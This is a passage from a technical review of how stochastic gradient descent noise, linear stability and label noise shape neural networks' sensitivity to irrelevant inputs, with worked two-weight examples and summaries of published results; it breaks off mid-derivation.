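So far the inequality holds only at the training examples. Ma and Ying extend it to nearby inputs by using the fact that moving the input from x to x + Δ changes W₁x by the same amount as adding W₁Δxᵀ/‖x‖² to W₁. If the weight gradient stays moderate when the weights move by up to some distance r, the input gradient stays moderate within a distance r‖x‖/‖W₁‖ of each training example. They use this to bound the error on new data, provided that most new inputs lie close to a training example.

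### Which minima SGD can settle at

Near a minimum with a perfect fit, one can approximate each example's loss by a quadratic. Let dₜ be the displacement of the weights from the minimum at step t. One SGD step then gives

dₜ₊₁ = (I − (η/b) Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ) dₜ, with the sum over the b examples in the batch.

At the minimum, every example's gradient is zero, so SGD does not move. Near it, each batch multiplies the displacement dₜ by a different matrix, so the displacement can shrink or grow. Ma and Ying call a minimum k-th order linearly stable if, for any distribution of starting points, the average of all k-fold products of the components of dₜ never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value. This condition bounds the average displacement for k = 1 and the average squared displacement for k = 2.

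A model with one weight and two examples shows why the order of stability matters. Suppose the losses on the two examples have curvatures 6 and 0, so the average is 3, and let η = 0.5. Full-batch gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 at each step, so it converges. SGD with a batch of one multiplies it by −2 or 1 with equal probability. The average factor is still −0.5, so the minimum is first-order stable. But the average squared factor is 2.5, which is above 1, so SGD moves away from a minimum where gradient descent would stay. If both examples had curvature 3, SGD would stay too. Sampling noise therefore rules out minima where a few examples have much larger weight gradients than the rest.

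From stability, Ma and Ying derive a limit for every single weight j (their Theorem 2):

(1/N) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ²ᵏ ≤ 2ᵏ bᵏ⁻¹ / ηᵏ

In the example, the left side for k = 2 is 36/2 = 18, and the right side for a batch of one is 4/0.25 = 16, so the limit correctly excludes this minimum. Adding up the limits over all K weights and applying the first-layer inequality (their Corollary 2) gives Theorem 3:

[(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ |∂f/∂xⱼ(xᵢ)|²ᵏ]^(1/2k) ≤ (‖W₁ᵀ‖ / minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖) · (K/b)^(1/2k) · √(2b/η)

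Here the norms are 2k-norms, which give large entries more weight as k grows.

For k = 1, the batch size cancels and the right side becomes √(2K/η). The same limit applies to gradient descent, so it comes from the step size, not from SGD noise. Batch size starts to matter at k = 2, where the right side is proportional to b^(1/4)/√η. Halving the right side then requires a batch 16 times smaller or a learning rate four times larger.

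The limits are also very loose. A fully connected network like the one in Ma and Ying's experiments has about 900,000 weights, so at η = 0.1 the k = 1 limit allows a mean squared weight gradient of about 18 million. Like Achille and Soatto's bound on information, the theorem shows the direction of the effect but little about its size.

### Tests on image networks

Ma and Ying trained a network with three hidden layers of 500 units on 5,000 images from five classes of Fashion-MNIST, and the convolutional network VGG-11 on 2,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate with the batch size fixed at 20, then varied the batch size with the learning rate fixed at 0.1. They ran each setting five times for 100,000 steps, long enough to reach a nearly perfect fit, and measured the root mean square of the weight gradient and of the input gradient over the training images.

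The two gradients rose and fell together across runs. Both tended to be smaller with larger learning rates and smaller batches. Results were similar for a 14-layer residual network trained on ten classes of CIFAR-100 and, in most cases, for measures based on k = 2 and k = 3.

This is the most direct evidence so far that SGD's settings change how strongly a network's output responds to its input. It does not isolate stability as the cause, because the number of steps was fixed, so the weights could move farther in runs with a larger learning rate, and runs with smaller batches processed fewer images. The experiments also measured the whole input gradient, so they do not show whether the networks became less sensitive to clutter or to the clothing itself.

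### A model with two weights in a row

The smallest two-layer model is f(x) = a·w·x, where w is the first layer and a the second. If we train it on a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, every pair with aw = 1 fits perfectly. The gradient of the output with respect to (a, w) is (w, a), so the total curvature is a² + w². With one example there is no sampling noise, and a minimum is stable if η(a² + w²) ≤ 2, where η is the learning rate. For η = 0.5, this requires a² + w² ≤ 4.

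| a | w | Slope aw | Total curvature | Stable at η = 0.5 | First-layer weight × its gradient | First-layer weight × whole gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes | 1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 9.1 | No | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 9.1 | No | 1 | 9.1 |

Near (3, 1/3), each step multiplies a displacement in the steep direction by about −3.6, so training cannot settle there. Near (1, 1), one step removes the displacement, to first order. All three rows describe the same function, so stability here affects which weights training can settle on but not how strongly the output responds to the input.

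This is an instance of an objection that Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised against flatness-based explanations in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Multiplying one ReLU layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the network's function unchanged, but it divides the first layer's gradient by α and multiplies the second layer's by α. Dinh and colleagues prove that choosing α appropriately can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. A sharp minimum can therefore have the same input gradient as a flat one.

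This objection does not affect Ma and Ying's first inequality. Rescaling multiplies ‖W₁‖ by α and divides the gradient for W₁ by α, so their product does not change, as the table's second-to-last column shows. The problem arises in the next step, which replaces the gradient for W₁ with the gradient for all the weights, and the value in the last column then varies ninefold for a single function.

Even the product of the weight norms is guaranteed to stay the same only when the whole layer is rescaled at once. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling individual neurons also changes measures of flatness. Two hidden units with first-layer weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, 1) give a slope of 2 for positive inputs, and the product of the norms is √2 × √2 = 2. Changing the weights to (10, 1) and (0.1, 1) leaves the slope at 2 but raises the product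 to about 10.

The objection also has a limit. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) notes that rescaling two layers can make a flat minimum sharp but can't make every sharp minimum arbitrarily flat. In the two-weight model, a² + w² is never less than 2|aw|, so even the flattest minimum that gives a particular function has a curvature of twice the function's slope. The slope at a stable minimum is therefore at most 1/η, which is 2 when η = 0.5. This constrains the function, but only by ruling out steep slopes. If the target were 3 at x = 1, every perfect fit would have a curvature of at least 6, and training at η = 0.5 could not settle at any of them.

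In practice, training rarely produces very unbalanced layers. Ma and Ying point out that with small steps, training a ReLU network nearly preserves the difference in size between neighbouring layers, which in the two-weight model is a² − w². In their fully connected network, ‖W₁‖ grew from 1.03 to 2.26 in 20,000 steps and then barely changed.

Larger SGD steps reduce the imbalance in size between two weights that are multiplied together. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) show in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* that, for weights a and w, each step multiplies a² − w² by exactly 1 − η²g², where η is the learning rate and g is the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the product aw. If the steps are not too large, fluctuating gradients gradually make the two weights equal in size. Once the model fits every example, g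 is zero and the imbalance stops shrinking.

### Training at the edge of stability

Linear stability describes SGD near a minimum, but training often reaches the stability limit long before it gets there. With full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) tends to rise to 2/η and then hover there while the loss keeps falling. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues described this in 2021 and called it the edge of stability.

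With SGD, the sharpness levels off below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity, Batch Sharpness, settles at 2/η. It is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, with larger gradients counting more. For the two examples with curvatures 6 and 0, the flat one has no gradient, so Batch Sharpness is 6, which is above the threshold of 4 even though the curvature of the full loss is only 3.

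In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size, while the full-batch sharpness levelled off at a lower value, which was lowest for small batches. To test whether 2/η was a real stability limit, they changed the learning rate or batch size partway through training. Changes that made the steps noisier or larger caused a spike in the loss only if Batch Sharpness had already reached 2/η. They note that earlier work on linear stability, including Ma and Ying's, gave thresholds for quadratic losses but did not explain how a network's curvature comes to meet them.

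Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the full-batch sharpness stays lower. Training steadily raises the sharpness at a rate α. Near the threshold, the weights begin to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and wide swings push them towards flatter regions with a strength β. SGD noise widens the swings, so the two forces balance at a lower sharpness:

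sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

where σ² is the variance of the SGD noise along the steepest direction. This variance is roughly proportional to 1/b, so halving the batch doubles the gap if α and β stay the same. At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200. If a batch of 64 held the sharpness at 180, a batch of 32 would hold it at about 160. Liao and colleagues report that the formula agreed with measurements on fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their proof covers a limited stretch of training and assumes that one direction is clearly steeper than all others. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds that SGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, also trains at this edge, in a way that depends on the batch size.

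These results strengthen the first half of Ma and Ying's argument by showing that the stability limit affects ordinary training. But the second half depends on the total curvature, which the largest eigenvalue controls only weakly. At a perfect fit with a single output, the Hessian can have up to N nonzero eigenvalues, so the total curvature can be up to N times the largest eigenvalue.

### Noise in the labels

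Stability rules out some minima but does not distinguish between the rest. Plain SGD stops moving once it reaches a stable minimum that fits every example. Label noise removes this limitation by keeping the weights moving after the fit is perfect.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, analysed SGD that adds fresh random noise to the label at every step. They proved that a perfect fit attracts the weights if and only if it is a local minimum, among perfect fits, of

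(1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇_θ f(xᵢ)‖²

which is the total curvature again. The mechanism resembles the swings at the edge of stability. Label noise shakes the weights along the gradients aᵢ. Where the valley is narrower on one side, the shaking produces a larger restoring force there, so on average the weights drift towards the wider side.

Blanc and colleagues' result covers only small movements near one solution. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended it to the whole path of training. They showed that SGD with label noise of variance σ² behaves as if it were minimising the loss plus ησ²/b times a penalty. For small learning rates, this penalty is a quarter of the total curvature. As the learning rate grows, the penalty puts more weight on the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian.

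Damian and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 from two starting points, both of which already classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. The first, reached by full-batch gradient descent, had 76% test accuracy. The second had only 48%, because the network had first memorised random labels. They then continued training with a batch size of 256, randomly flipping labels with probability 0.2. The total curvature fell, and test accuracy rose to the level of ordinary SGD from the first starting point and to within 1% of it from the second. Larger learning rates had a stronger effect, as the theory predicts.

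Label noise can change the function a network learns as well as its weights. Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on points along a line. Without label noise, the curve a network fitted to the points depended on its random starting weights. With label noise, the curves switched between bending up and bending down nearly as few times as possible. In one comparison, the final curve was about 5.2 long without label noise and about 4.3 long with it. The network with label noise reached the shorter curve long after it had fitted the data.

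But in the two-weight model, label noise changes the weights without changing the average slope. At η = 0.1, both (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) are stable, and plain SGD would stay at either. If the label is randomly 0.9 or 1.1 at each step, Aladrah and colleagues' formula implies that, starting from (3, 1/3), a² − w² falls from 8.9 to about 1% of that in roughly 39,000 steps. The weights end near (1, 1), while the slope fluctuates around 1 throughout. In a single-layer model, label noise does not produce even this shift in the weights, because the gradient of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with respect to its weights is (x₁, x₂) whatever the weights are, which makes the penalty constant.

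### Where ordinary SGD noise acts

Without label noise, the gradient for one example is its residual times aᵢ. If all the residuals have a similar size r, the covariance of the SGD noise is roughly r²/b times the Hessian. Like label noise, this noise is then strongest in the directions of highest curvature, but it shrinks as the fit improves. For squared loss on a fixed dataset without label noise, *TPV* (2025) derives a similar relation, in which the total noise is proportional to the variance of the residuals times the total curvature, divided by b.

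Later work finds the same alignment between noise and curvature in other settings. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves that, in its model, the ratio of noise variance to curvature lies between two fixed positive constants in every direction. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds a positive correlation between the two in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

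Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, show that the noise variance is often not strictly proportional to the curvature. In single fully connected layers, the variance along a direction grew as the curvature raised to a power between 1 and 2. This power was close to 1 for squared loss and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy. With a power of 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the noise variance.

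Zhang and colleagues' derivation bears more directly on invariance than their result does. They match each example in one batch with a similar example of the same class in another, then use the same identity as Ma and Ying to convert the difference between the two into an equivalent change of weights. Differences within a class are by definition nuisance variation, so in this account nuisances cause the noise. But the derivation treats the equivalent weight changes as about equally strong in all directions, which discards information about which nuisance caused them. It therefore does not show that the noise reduces sensitivity to those nuisances in particular.

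A preference for flatness does not always mean minimising one fixed penalty. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which ordinary minibatch noise makes the weights cycle forever, much like the closed loops that Chaudhari and Soatto described.

### What the limit leaves free

Now give the two-weight model a second input that is zero in every training example:

f(x) = a(w·x₁ + u·x₂)

At the training input (1, 0), the gradient with respect to u is a·x₂ = 0, so the total curvature is still a² + w² and does not depend on u. With a = w = 1 and u = 50, the minimum is as flat and stable as before, yet the output has a slope of 50 along x₂. This does not violate Ma and Ying's inequality, because u is part of the first layer and raises ‖W₁‖ to about 50. The limit on sensitivity rises with ‖W₁‖, and the stability condition does not limit ‖W₁‖. As ‖W₁‖ grows, the region around each training example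 that their extension covers shrinks in proportion.

Label noise does not act on u either, but it can change a, and therefore the slope along x₂, which is au. Let u = 0.5. If training starts at a = 3 and w = 1/3, label noise lowers this slope from 1.5 to 0.5. If it starts at a = 1/3 and w = 3, label noise raises the slope from 0.17 to 0.5. The weights become balanced and the training examples look the same in both cases. Whether the network becomes more or less sensitive to the nuisance therefore depends on where training started.

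Where the nuisance does vary in the data, stability limits the network's response to it only by limiting the overall length of the input gradient. A gradient of length 1 that points along the lighting satisfies this limit as well as one that points along the shape of the cat, so any preference between them has to come from fitting the labels. Ma and Ying's bound limits total sensitivity, and a network can satisfy it without being invariant to anything.

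The ceiling also depends on how the input is measured. Dinh and colleagues point out that an invertible preprocessing step, such as rescaling each pixel, can greatly change the relative size of the input gradient at different points without changing the predictions. They also note that a shift of one to four pixels in an image can produce a large Euclidean distance. Even if the input gradient is small, the output can therefore change a lot when an object moves slightly, although the object's position is a nuisance that the network should ignore.

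## How SGD noise shrinks weights the task does not need

The stability of SGD limits how strongly a network's output responds to its input overall, but it does not favour one input direction over another. In *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) argue that SGD noise shrinks the first-layer weights on every input outside the support of the target function, which is the set of inputs that affect its output. If those weights reach zero, no hidden unit responds to these irrelevant inputs, a property called feature invariance. They argue that gradient descent (GD) usually gives only output invariance, meaning that the network's output does not depend on the irrelevant inputs but hidden units may still respond to them.

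### One path through two layers

Take an input x that varies in the training data but does not help to predict the target y. A first-layer weight w connects it to a hidden unit, and a second-layer weight a connects that unit to the output, so this path adds awx to the output. Let r again be the residual, and let ξ be the average of r·x over a batch. With half the squared error as the loss, one training step gives

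w′ = w − ηaξ and a′ = a − ηwξ

Under GD, ξ equals aw times the mean square of x, so training pushes the product aw to zero. As in the earlier two-weight model, small steps leave w² − a² almost unchanged, so the weight that starts smaller is the one that reaches zero. If training starts from w = 1 and a = 0.6, this difference is 0.64, so training ends near w = 0.8 and a = 0. The output then no longer depends on x, but the hidden unit still responds to it with a slope of 0.8. If the starting values were swapped, w would reach zero and the hidden unit would not depend on x either.

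For steps of any size, Aladrah and colleagues' formula for two multiplied weights gives the exact change:

w′² − a′² = (1 − η²ξ²)(w² − a²)

Under GD, ξ goes to zero along with aw, so the factor soon becomes 1. If η = 0.1 and x has a mean square of 1, training removes only about 2% of the imbalance in total, and w ends at 0.79.

Under SGD, ξ can stay large. Beneventano and colleagues use a dataset of two examples, both with x = 1, whose labels are 1 and −1. The best prediction is zero, which leaves a residual of 1 or −1 on each example. With a batch size of one, ξ² is therefore 1 at every step, even though ξ averages to zero. At η = 0.1, each step multiplies the imbalance between w² and a² by 0.99, so it halves in about 69 steps and falls to 1% of its starting value in about 460. Meanwhile, the average gradient keeps the product aw near zero. Once w² and a² are also nearly equal, both weights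 must be small, so the hidden unit stops responding to x.

Each step multiplies the sum of the weights, w + a, by 1 − ηξ and their difference, w − a, by 1 + ηξ. As ξ switches between 1 and −1, both quantities grow by 10% about as often as they shrink by 10%. The weights shrink over time because one increase and one decrease together multiply each quantity by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. When a is close to zero, the effect on w is about the same as weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) of strength ηξ²/2, which is 0.05 here. Averaging over a batch of b independent examples divides the typical ξ² by b, so a batch of ten takes about ten times as many steps to shrink the weights by the same amount.

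### Speed and destination

Beneventano and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies to linear networks of any depth trained with squared error. It assumes that the irrelevant inputs are uncorrelated with the target and with the relevant inputs. Let v be the mean square of an irrelevant input, and let q be the squared strength with which the later layers pass on a hidden unit's activation (a² in the path above). On average, one step multiplies the unit's first-layer weight on that input by

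- 1 − ηqv under GD
- 1 − ηqv − (η²/2b)q²c² under SGD

where c measures how much the squared input varies between examples. (A later proposition in the paper has b² in place of b, but the variance of a batch average falls as 1/b, which supports the version given here.)

The extra term arises when SGD goes through the whole dataset before reusing any example. Suppose two examples have x = 1 and x = 3, both with target zero, and ηa² = 0.05. The mean square of x is 5, so two GD steps multiply w by about 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Two SGD steps, one on each example, multiply it by about 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.5225, which is smaller because two unequal factors have a smaller product than two equal factors with the same average. If SGD draws its batches independently, the average factor is the same as for GD.

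This term cannot produce feature invariance on its own, because it contains q² and so vanishes even faster than the GD term once the later layers stop using a hidden unit. Variation in the inputs therefore makes the weights shrink faster without changing where they end up. Beneventano and colleagues also distinguish between how fast the weights shrink and where they end up, and attribute the change in where they end up to output errors that training cannot remove.

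The next two results concern diagonal networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights, one per layer. GD makes the output ignore the irrelevant inputs in about 1/η steps (Proposition 1). But the probability that the first layer alone removes all of them is less than 1/Lᵏ, where L is the number of layers and k is the number of irrelevant inputs. With two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, that is less than one in a thousand. If no linear model can fit the labels exactly, SGD very probably removes the irrelevant inputs in the first layer as well (Proposition 2). With two layers, this takes a number of steps proportional to b/η².

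Training with SGD therefore has two phases. In the first, which takes about 1/η steps, the loss falls and the network learns the target function. Training by GD with small steps ends here. In the second phase, SGD keeps oscillating around the set of solutions that give the same function, and drifts along that set towards balanced weights over about b/η² steps.

In deeper chains, noise may leave one weight well away from zero. Beneventano and colleagues claim that every weight eventually reaches zero, after a waiting time that grows extremely fast with depth, but their own formula makes this doubtful. In a chain of three weights, one step multiplies the difference between the squares of any two by 1 − η²k²ξ², where k is the third weight. Noise drives the two smallest weights to zero at a geometric rate. When the pair includes the largest weight, k is one of these shrinking weights, so the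 factor approaches 1 too quickly to remove the rest of the difference, and the largest weight can stay large. If that weight is in the first layer, the hidden unit keeps responding to the irrelevant input.

Fully connected networks differ because their later weights also carry the relevant inputs and so cannot all vanish. Here the penalty that Blanc and colleagues derived for label noise, the mean squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights, is a better guide. Take a two-layer linear network with one output, output weights a, first-layer weights w on a relevant input and u on an irrelevant one. If the two inputs are uncorrelated and have variances v₁ and v₂, the penalty is

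(v₁ + v₂)‖a‖² + v₁‖w‖² + v₂‖u‖²

Label noise therefore penalises u directly as long as the irrelevant input varies. It penalises w, the weight on the relevant input, in the same way, and only the need to fit the target keeps w from shrinking to zero.

### Experiments on synthetic targets and images

Beneventano and colleagues' main experiments used 15 normally distributed input variables, of which only the first five affected the target. The target was either the sum of those five variables or the sine of the sum. They generated 5,000 input vectors and used each one twice, adding a small random number to the label in one copy and subtracting it in the other. No network could fit both copies, so there was always some residual error, which the mechanism requires.

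The networks had three hidden layers of 15 units. Under GD, the first-layer weights on the ten irrelevant inputs shrank for a while and then stopped. Under SGD they kept shrinking towards zero, as they did under GD with weight decay. The speed under SGD was proportional to η/b. GD and SGD reached similar losses. The later layers showed no comparable shrinkage, and the first layer at the end of training depended much more on the starting weights under GD than under SGD.

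The effect was less uniform in ReLU networks, where some rows of the first layer lost their irrelevant weights and others did not. A ReLU unit is active on only part of the data, and an input that is uncorrelated with the target over the whole dataset may be correlated with it there, so the gradient can increase an irrelevant weight. A ReLU network can also fit the target exactly without removing the irrelevant input from its first layer. Suppose the target is x₁, which is positive in every example, and two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂). Their average is exactly x₁ when both units are active, although each responds to x₂. Beneventano and colleagues prove that a step can still shrink irrelevant weights after the network has fitted the target, but they do not prove that these weights converge to zero.

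When fully connected networks were trained on MNIST digits, smaller batches gave similar test losses to larger ones, but the first-layer weights were more clearly concentrated on the region where the digits appear. The corner pixels are blank in every image, so without weight decay their weights never change and cannot account for this difference.

The CIFAR-10 experiment is harder to interpret. Beneventano and colleagues froze a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained a small three-layer network on its 512 output features. They did not know in advance which features were irrelevant, so they first trained with strong weight decay to find out, and found that the classifier needed only about nine directions. They report that SGD also shrank the weights the classifier did not need, but the trained first layer they display came from SGD and weight decay together, and weight decay alone would shrink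 the same weights.

### Which nuisances the mechanism covers

The imbalance stops shrinking once the network fits every example perfectly, so the mechanism needs lasting residual error. This error can come from noisy labels or from a network too simple to fit the target.

The irrelevant input also has to vary, because SGD noise doesn't change the weights on constant inputs. Weight decay does shrink these weights, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, they halve in about 700 steps. Adding noise to the inputs also shrinks them.

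In these theorems, whether an input is "irrelevant" depends on its correlations, whereas a nuisance is an input that carries no information about the output. If y = x² and x is distributed symmetrically around zero, x determines y completely but is uncorrelated with it, so a linear network treats x as irrelevant even though it is not a nuisance. Brightness may be a nuisance, carrying no information about whether an animal is a cat or a dog, but still be correlated with the animal's size, which the network needs. The assumption that relevant and irrelevant inputs are uncorrelated then fails.

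Even when the theorems apply, the invariance they give is narrow. A zero weight in the first layer removes one fixed direction in input space, such as a single pixel or a fixed combination of pixels. The first layer cannot remove background clutter this way, because the pixels that show a sofa behind the cat in one photograph can show the cat itself in the next. For the same reason, it cannot remove variation in an object's position. SGD noise can make a network completely ignore a useless sensor, in its features as well as its output, but this argument does not extend to the nuisances that make image recognition difficult.

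### Collapse onto smaller networks

Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, study a related effect on whole hidden units. They define an "invariant set" as a region of weight space that SGD cannot leave once it has entered (this is unrelated to invariance to an input). For example, if all the weights into and out of a hidden unit are zero, and its activation function maps zero to zero, then its gradients are all zero and its weights stay at zero. Similarly, two units in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical.

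SGD noise can pull the weights towards such a set even when this raises the training loss. In a model with a single hidden unit, Chen and colleagues prove that the unit collapses if the label noise is strong enough relative to the correlation between input and target. The two-layer path shows where this threshold comes from. Suppose x has variance 1 and y = βx plus noise of variance 1, with β positive. When both weights are near zero, the signal makes w + a grow by about ηβ per step on a logarithmic scale, while the noise shrinks it by about η²/2b. The path therefore collapses if

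β < η/2b

At η = 0.1 and a batch size of one, the threshold is 0.05. An irrelevant input has β = 0, so it always falls below the threshold. With 10,000 training examples, chance would give it an apparent β of about 0.01, which GD would fit and SGD would discard. But SGD would also discard an input with a true β of 0.01, because the noise removes any weakly predictive input, whether or not it is a nuisance.

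Chen and colleagues find the same threshold behaviour in a two-layer linear network, where noise prevents the network from learning the weakest components of the data. They suggest that this explains why training for a long time at a high learning rate helps. Lowering the learning rate later also lowers the threshold, but components that have shrunk a lot take a long time to grow back.

They then trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and counted the independent units in each layer, meaning those that had neither vanished nor become near-copies of others. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units. At the high rate, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps, but training longer at that rate reduced the number of independent units further and gave higher accuracy after the learning rate dropped. A dependence on η/b, the ratio of learning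 rate to batch size, would predict that larger batches have the opposite effect to higher learning rates, but the results did not follow this simple pattern.

These effects do not, in general, make a layer insensitive to a nuisance. A unit whose weights have shrunk to zero no longer responds to lighting, but if the remaining units mix lighting with shape, the layer is still sensitive to lighting. Making units identical does not remove this sensitivity either, for the same reason that dropout's redundant copies do not.

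Chen and colleagues' survey of work on large learning rates describes a similar preference for sparse solutions. It cites results by Nacson, Pesme and others showing that large steps and stochastic gradients push diagonal linear networks towards using few inputs, which makes the output invariant to the unused ones. The survey also reports that Andriushchenko and others observed that long training at a large learning rate keeps the loss high and strengthens the preference for sparsity. In a deep network, however, sparsity usually means that few hidden units are active or distinct, and those few may still respond to nuisances.

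### Balanced noise

The imbalance in the two-layer path is one case of the rescaling between neighbouring layers that Dinh and colleagues described, which changes the weights but not the loss. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD noise moves the weights along such equal-loss directions towards a single point, which they call a noise equilibrium, where the gradient noise in the two layers is balanced. GD with very small steps instead keeps the imbalance set by its starting weights.

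For a two-layer linear network UWx that has learned the best linear function, with label noise that is independent of the input and no weight decay, the balance condition is

W Σ̄ₓ Wᵀ = Uᵀ Σ̄_ε U

Here Σ̄ₓ and Σ̄_ε are the covariance matrices of the inputs and the label noise, each divided by its trace. Under this condition, if the label noise affects every output, the second layer uses every direction in which the inputs move the hidden layer. An irrelevant input that moved the hidden layer would therefore change the output, but the output of the best linear function does not depend on irrelevant inputs. The first-layer weights of any irrelevant input that varies in the data must therefore be zero. So in this model the noise equilibrium implies feature invariance for any number of hidden units.

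Unlike weight decay, which always favours layers with balanced weights, noise balance can leave one layer much larger than the other if the inputs or the label noise are stronger in some directions than in others. Under the same conditions, it can also lead to a sharper minimum than the starting point. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that SGD has no general preference for flat solutions. When a two-layer tanh network was trained to reproduce its 40 inputs from noisy targets, the hidden features learned by SGD matched the linear theory closely, while those learned by GD did not.

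Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive similar balance conditions from an effective loss. To first order in the learning rate, and without weight decay, SGD behaves as if it were minimising

L(θ) + (η/4) E‖∇L_B(θ)‖²

where L_B is the loss on a random batch. They call the pull of the second term an entropic force, by analogy with forces in physics that come from random motion. At any local minimum of this effective loss, all the layers of a ReLU network have the same mean squared gradient, and for every hidden unit the incoming and outgoing weights do too.

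On the path from an irrelevant input, the gradients with respect to the incoming weight w and the outgoing weight a are aξ and wξ, so balance requires w² = a². Since aw = 0, both weights are zero. But if a single hidden unit receives both a relevant and an irrelevant input, balance only relates a² to the combined size of the unit's incoming weights. How that size divides between the two inputs has to be determined by the fit to the data. Entropic forces therefore do not imply insensitivity to a nuisance without further assumptions about the task.

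Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, show that SGD noise does not always remove weights the task can do without. They trained a linear residual network, whose layers add their output to their input,

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x

to reproduce x from noisy targets. Setting W₁ and W₂ to zero solves the task. With label noise of equal strength in every direction, SGD instead chose layers I + W₁ and I + W₂ that were close to rotations or reflections and undid each other. With unequal noise, the first layer stretched each direction in proportion to the fourth root of its noise variance, so a direction with 16 times the variance got twice the stretch.

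Writing each W as a product of two trainable matrices, W = AB, made W collapse to zero in both layers without weight decay, although the network could still represent exactly the same functions. When A and B are both zero, there is no gradient noise, because the gradient for A has B as a factor and vice versa. If W is trained directly, its gradients stay noisy even at zero, because the layers pass the signal through regardless of their weights. Residual networks with ReLU units inside each factored block also collapsed.

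Every input in these experiments is part of the target, so they do not show a network becoming insensitive to a nuisance. They show that whether noise removes an unnecessary weight can depend on how the network is parameterised. Arditi and colleagues predict SGD's solutions by minimising the effective loss, and they note that they do not prove SGD reaches those solutions. Their predictions were less accurate when the covariances of the inputs and the label noise had different principal directions.

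### When noise makes the first layer more sensitive

Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Beneventano and colleagues. Their target depends on only a few directions, often just one, in a high-dimensional input. They split each hidden unit's first-layer weights into a signal part along those directions and a complement along all the others. The complement makes the unit respond to changes in the input that don't affect the target, so a network that learned to ignore those changes would shrink the complement.

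Instead, SGD enlarged the complement and gave it structure. Each step adds a multiple of the current input to every unit's weights. The irrelevant part of that input is random, but the multiples all depend on the network's error on the same example, so the weights of many units change together. Over many steps this creates spikes, which are a few patterns across the hidden units that respond to irrelevant inputs far more strongly than expected by chance. Demir and Doğan show that such shared responses add variance to the output, which raises the error on new data.

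In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 2,000 training steps, the largest spike had a size of about 63, compared with a maximum of about 4 for the starting weights. The largest spike made up only 5.5% of the complement's average squared length, but was 40% as large as the average squared signal. The complement's average squared length was therefore about 1.15, up from about 1 at the start.

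They then compared ordinary SGD with a version that fixed each unit's complement in its original direction and trained only its length, the signal and the output weights. With 300 inputs and 300 ReLU units, this version had a lower test error, although its signal grew at about the same rate. Also fixing the lengths and tying the signal to the output weights cut the trainable parameters from 90,300 to 301 with almost no change in test error. Demir and Doğan note that freezing the directions also stopped the complement from growing longer, so the comparison does not show that the spikes themselves caused ordinary SGD's higher error. The method also requires knowing the relevant directions in advance.

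| | Beneventano and colleagues | Demir and Doğan |
|---|---|---|
| Network in the main theory | Linear, sometimes diagonal | Two layers with a smooth nonlinear activation; ReLU in most simulations |
| Training data | A fixed dataset, used repeatedly | A new example at every step |
| Batch size | Any | One |
| Source of lasting error | Noisy labels, or a target the model cannot fit | A noiseless target that the network has not fully fitted |
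| Length of training | Until the weights settle | A fixed multiple of the number of inputs |
| Weight decay | None in the main results | Optional, on the second layer only |
| What the theory follows | Mainly the average change in each weight | The covariance of the weights across units |

Much of the disagreement disappears if one extends the two-layer path to a hidden unit with many inputs. Let w now be the vector of its first-layer weights, and let r be the residual on a single example. For a linear unit, or a ReLU unit that is active, one SGD step changes ‖w‖² − a² by

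η²r²(a²‖x‖² − (w·x)²)

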